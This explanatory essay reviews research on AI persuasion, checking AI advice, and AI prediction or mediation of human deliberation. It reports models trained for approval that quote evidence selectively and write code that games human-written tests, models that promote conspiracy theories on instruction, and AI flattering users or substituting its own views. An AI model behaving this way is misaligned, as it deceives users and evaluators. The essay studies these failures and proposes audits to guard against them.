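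In the 2025 persuasion experiments, even mild selection for persuasiveness made some models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. It predicted human judgement, like the models described earlier, but they used it to choose what the AI would write. For each turn, another model wrote at least 12 replies and the predictor picked the one it rated most persuasive. With two open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The gain in persuasion was smaller for leading commercial models, but choosing among 12 replies is a much weaker form of optimisation than full training.

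### Evidence, limits and opposing advisers

Giving people evidence helps most when the AI hasn't been trained to win their approval. The AI in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study had no such training, and its quotations raised raters' accuracy at first. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the models were trained to win approval, even though they had the source passage or could run the program. The models quoted the passage selectively and wrote programs that passed the kinds of test people tend to write. It would be safer for someone other than the AI to choose some of the evidence, for example by running tests not used in the model's training.

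People also need time to check the evidence. In the 2026 persuasion study, a typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes, which would leave about 23 seconds to check each of 37 claims. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's responses made it less persuasive, but participants also felt they had learned less, so such limits might also remove useful information.

Even accurate evidence can mislead if the AI leaves something out. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o still raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 11.5 points, so checking each statement wouldn't have protected those participants.

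An opposing adviser has a reason to supply what the first one left out. In the debate experiments, people gave up fewer correct answers when an AI defended those answers, although rhetoric could still sway the verdict. In the conspiracy study, an AI rebutted the first AI's false claims in a second conversation rather than a debate. In the first experiment, this reduced belief in the conspiracy by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before participants had talked to any AI. The researchers had also told participants that the first AI had misled them, and the rebuttal came immediately, so a real opponent would probably achieve less. An opponent also helps little if both AIs have the same misconception.

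Developers can also build limits on persuasion into the model. When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 did so in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 followed the instruction in 88% to 97% of conversations. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its effect on belief by about two-thirds, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory. These measures work only if the person giving the instructions can't remove them, and the version of GPT-4o without safeguards shows that retraining can remove them.

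### Telling people which advice was right

Checking the AI's advice against the truth works whatever the reason for its errors. Jones and colleagues tested this with 420 students. About half had conversations with an AI, and the rest saw only one-line hints. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of. The table shows how often it succeeded.

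| AI's record in the first four conversations | Students told the right answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students' trust in the AI with the bad record and the one with the good record differed by 10 points, which could easily be due to chance. With feedback, they resisted the AI with the bad record much better. But those who had learned that the AI was always right were the most likely to give up a correct answer. This trust would make people likely to follow an AI that is reliable on routine questions but wrong on an important one. Feedback also helped less when students were unsure of their answer. In an earlier experiment, an AI that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of unsure students.

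Users often can't get this feedback, so an independent auditor would have to collect it. The auditor could randomly sample an assistant's answers, have experts check them without a time limit, and compare their verdicts with those of ordinary users. The sample wouldn't need to be huge to detect a change as large as the one Wen and colleagues found. If users judged 50 wrong answers from the model before training and 50 from after, a rise in acceptance from 41% to 65% would be about 2.5 times the standard error. Detecting rare failures would take far larger samples, or a deliberate search among the questions where mistakes do the most harm.

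There is little direct evidence for audits, because these experiments tested feedback to individuals and training on verified answers, not a permanent auditing programme. If developers train a model on auditors' verdicts, the model may learn what the auditors miss, so some of the auditors' questions and verdicts should never be used in training.

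## What if the question has no agreed answer?

When a question has no agreed answer, the best available standard may be what people would conclude after careful thought. AI has helped groups reach such conclusions, but it has predicted them poorly. A September 2026 test was based on a South Korean poll about whether to finish two nuclear reactors. With all six AI models, the simulated citizens ended with a majority against finishing them, while 59% of the real participants who took a side were in favour. People also disagree after careful thought, so anyone who builds such a predictor has to choose whose judgement to predict.

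### Considered judgement as the standard

PolitiFact can use figures to check whether Massachusetts cut its spending, but it can't rate answers about whether the state should have done so, because that is a question of value.

The best-known account of how to reason about questions of value is reflective equilibrium, a term the philosopher John Rawls introduced in 1971. A person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases, and where they conflict she revises whichever she is less sure of. Suppose Ann believes the state should pay only for services most residents use, but also that it should pay for schools for deaf children, which few families use. She might replace her principle with a new one, that the state should pay for essential services people can't buy for themselves. She then has to check what the new principle implies about other cases, such as mountain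 rescue. In the "wide" version, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them.

Ann reaches equilibrium when her principles and judgements support each other and nothing she considers makes her revise them. This is close to Arbital's test, in which further reflection doesn't change a person's answers. A related idea is that the right answer for Ann is the one she would give under ideal conditions, with full information, plenty of time and nobody pressing her. On that view, even her slow judgement is an estimate of that answer and can be wrong by her own standards. Researchers can observe what Ann concludes after a week, but not what she would conclude under ideal conditions.

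### How long, in what order, and would she accept the result?

PolitiFact's verdict on Romney's claim shows that Ann stopped her research too early. She has no similar check on when to stop thinking about a question of value. She could stop once extra time rarely changes her answer, but people also stop changing their minds because they are tired or have already committed to an answer.

Ann may also reach different consistent views depending on the order in which she considers the arguments. If she thinks about deaf children first, she gives up her principle. If she first spends an hour applying the principle to stadiums and golf courses, she may grow so confident in it that she gives up her view about the schools instead.

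Groups have this problem even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose three residents rank three uses for a budget surplus:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Tax cut | Schools | Roads |
| Bob | Schools | Roads | Tax cut |
| Carol | Roads | Tax cut | Schools |

A majority of the residents prefers the tax cut to schools, schools to roads, and roads to the tax cut. If they vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the option added last always wins.

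The choice of arguments matters too. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed three large deliberative polls, in which people answer questions before and after a structured discussion. It concluded that deliberation can bring people together or drive them apart, depending on the issue, the arguments raised and the opinions they start with.

Ann might reject the conclusion that an AI predicts she would reach. If it told her that a year of reading would turn her against state schools, she could take this as a reason to reconsider, or as a sign that the reading would distort her judgement. Her reaction today can't settle which is right, because she hasn't read the arguments. But if she still rejected the conclusion after reading them, it would be hard to call it her judgement.

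### One county, 21 judges

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* how much it matters whose judgement a model predicts. They studied 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates at bail hearings in Harris County, Texas. Each time, the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond, with no money up front, or set cash bail.

For each judge, the researchers found all the small decision trees that predicted her decisions about as well as the best one. A decision tree is a short series of questions, such as whether the defendant is over 24. In about 18% of cases, every tree for that judge predicted the wrong decision. The researchers read 100 of these cases and traced every wrong prediction to mistakes in the records or facts missing from the data, such as how violent an assault had been.

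The researchers then removed all such cases. For 17 of the 21 judges, a single small tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. This makes the judges look more predictable than they are, because the removed cases were the ones that the trees got wrong. Before the removal, the best tree for the median judge matched 78% of decisions.

The trees usually did much worse on other judges' cases. One judge's trees were wrong on about 6% of her own cases but far more often on those of two colleagues. When the researchers paired similar cases, the outcomes matched 76% of the time if the same judge decided both, but only about 55% of the time if different judges did. Removing the unpredictable cases probably widened this gap, since it made each judge look more self-consistent. Bail hearings are also quick, so these judges might agree more if they had longer to think.

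A model trained on all 21 judges would learn a blend that might match none of them, while a model of one judge would copy her habits, including how she treats young defendants. For two of the judges, the decision trees gave opposite predictions in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or under. Even an accurate prediction of either judge can't show whether one of them is making a mistake or the two weigh liberty and public safety differently.

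### AI-written group statements

Instead of choosing one person's judgement, a group can work out a shared position. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator for this in experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A typical group had five members, who never spoke to each other directly:

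1. Each member privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the best drafts from those predictions.
3. The members ranked these drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system revised the statement, and the members voted again.

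The system therefore predicts people's judgements in order to choose drafts, but leaves the final vote to them.

In 75 groups, one person acted as a human mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals. The AI's statements were also longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

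The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues found that the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question grew by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change when people only read and rated each other's opinions, which suggests that mediation helped. The mediator didn't necessarily have to be an AI, since opinions seemed to converge similarly when a human mediator's statement won.

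The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no experts, and the system doesn't check facts, so a group could endorse a statement that rests on a false belief.

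The language model behind these results is now very old. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some people reflected on an issue with an AI before discussing it in a group. Average opinion moved against facial recognition technology and work requirements for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. It moved in the same direction with and without the AI, so the AI doesn't seem to have steered people to one side. The paper suggests that such reflection may prepare groups to reach a deeper consensus.

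Critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. The paper adds that endorsement is too weak a test, because participants also need to trace and contest how the system represents them. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider it fair. But fairness is also a question of value. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and the revised statements gave their opinions a weight of 36%, which people would disagree about whether to call fair.

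Larger groups would make the statements harder to check. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a 2026 essay by Tessler and others, points out that if an AI summarises 1,000 opinions, people will find it hard to tell whether it has invented some of them. The essay treats this as a problem of scalable oversight and proposes a solution much like amplification. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the AI would write a statement for each table, then combine the statements ten at a time. People could inspect the statements at every level. But as with the book summaries described earlier, a minor point lost at the first level would be missing from the later levels.

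### Can AI predict a deliberative poll?

Deliberative polls offer a direct test of whether AI can predict considered judgement. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. A random sample of people answer questions about an issue, read balanced briefings, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and then answer the same questions again.

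Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce a 2017 poll on whether South Korea should resume building two reactors. They created 498 AI agents, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real survey respondent. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table shows what share of those who took a side wanted to resume construction.

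| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |
| Range across six models | 28.7–89.0% | 34.0–63.3% | 30.6–49.1% |

The closest model missed the final result by about ten points. Repeating the participants' first answers would have missed by only two, though this poll suited that method because overall opinion hardly changed.

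The agents exchanged arguments and often changed sides, as people in a real discussion might. But their final opinions were similar to those they reached when each agent saw only its own statements, so most of the change didn't come from other agents' arguments. When the researchers presented an opposing argument as something the agent had said earlier, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides.

The real participants had three days, with experts and moderators, while the agents had only five facts about the people they represented. Richer profiles didn't help in the same paper's test on eight other policy questions, though they might help here. In that test, one model's answers were on average 30 points from the national survey results with basic demographic facts, and 31 points with full life stories.

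In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) ran a similar test using America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 US voters. On five questions about the opposing party, the voters' hostility fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Among voters simulated with GPT-5.1, it rose by 0.50 points. With three other models it fell by 1.04 to 1.42 points, and with a fifth it didn't change. The real voters had also met and talked, while the models had only read briefings.

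That difference doesn't easily explain one of Wali and Tayyab's results. When they replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility still fell by 0.75 points in both models they tested. That fall is over three times the change in the real voters, and political arguments can't have caused it.

Simulated groups also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) used AI models to stand in for people who had discussed a logic puzzle. All members reached the same answer in 86% of the groups simulated with one model and 96% with another, compared with 24% of the human groups.

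AI had more success when real people did the thinking. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models, some about policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls and others about travel. Across 65 proposals, the average changes of opinion after the policy chats were positively correlated with the changes in the polls, but there was no such correlation after the travel chats.

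The chats did not fully substitute for deliberation. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the polls, but did not narrow in the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the AI may have told people what they wanted to hear, which someone from the other party would be less likely to do. They also warn against training models to match the polls, since an AI might sometimes inform people better than a poll does.

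### Should anyone act on predicted deliberation?

Real deliberation is slow and expensive. According to Tessler's 2026 essay, it took 20 years and rounds of public consultation to reform how the US allocates donated kidneys. A model can make a prediction in seconds, and could do so for people who never have time to attend an assembly. It can also treat identical cases the same way, whereas a defendant's release in Harris County seems to depend partly on which judge is on duty.

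But consistency also means repeating the same mistake in every similar case. Manchanda and colleagues don't propose replacing judges, and they argue that people must always be able to appeal to a human. The 100 cases they read support this, because in all of them the data were wrong or left out something the judge knew.

A deeper objection is that people may accept a decision because they had a say in it, rather than because it matches what they would have chosen. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a website meant to give people that say by having AI agents deliberate for absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, joins discussions on its own and writes opinions in the user's name. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent writes, and a weekly email shows them a contribution that may misrepresent them.

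These safeguards have gaps. An AI chooses which contribution to show by comparing each one with the agent's notes, so it may miss an error that comes from the notes. Opinions were also more alike when agents wrote them from their notes than when they wrote them after an interview on the topic, although only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The agents may have expressed the AI's default view instead of what their users thought.

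Prediction also skips what people learn about an issue by taking part in deliberative polls. If an AI merely told Ann that she would support a tax rise after a week's thought, she would be no better able to defend it or to notice when circumstances had changed. Supporters can reply that most people never get invited to an assembly, so they would lose nothing. That reply is good only if predictions add to existing deliberation. If governments used them to replace it, developers would also run out of fresh human judgements to train on.

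Mistakes would also be hard to notice. A prediction about Massachusetts's budget can be checked against published figures, but there is nothing to check a prediction about Ann's values against if the deliberation never took place. Because the simulations have done so badly, it seems reasonable to use predictions to draft proposals, as the Habermas Machine does, but not to choose between them. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments for people to consider, though they haven't tested whether the arguments reflect what real groups think.

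### What researchers can test without an answer key

The most direct test is to compare predictions with slow judgements that the model was not given. Researchers should score predictions about individuals as well as totals. If 570 of 1,000 people support a policy and 100 people on each side switch, support stays at 57%. A model that predicted no change would be right about the total but wrong about 200 people.

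The researchers also need to know how often a person would reach the same conclusion if they deliberated again. Suppose each person reaches their usual conclusion in 90% of deliberations and the opposite one in the rest, independently each time. Two deliberations by the same person would then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and no model could match more than 90% of new conclusions on average. Without repeating some deliberations, researchers can't tell whether a score of 85% is mediocre or close to the limit.

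Researchers can test for order effects by giving the same arguments to two randomly chosen groups in different orders. If 70% support a policy after one order and 55% after the other, then, apart from sampling error, the order changes the answer of at least 15% of people. A good model should predict that difference. It would be more honest to report that these people have no settled view than to pick one order and present the result as their judgement. A stable judgement isn't necessarily a good one, since people can keep a prejudice whatever order they hear the arguments in.

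Researchers can also ask people whether they endorse what an AI says on their behalf. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 people wrote their opinion on an issue and then rated an AI summary of many people's opinions, including on how well it represented their own. People should write first because a fluent summary could otherwise shape the opinion it is supposed to represent. Similarly, people should deliberate before they see a prediction of their judgement and the reasons for it. Some should be given a prediction made for somebody else, without being told. If they endorse it as often as other people endorse their own predictions, endorsement is little evidence of accuracy.

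Developers should keep some of these ratings out of training, because a model trained to win endorsement could learn to write vague statements that almost anyone would accept.
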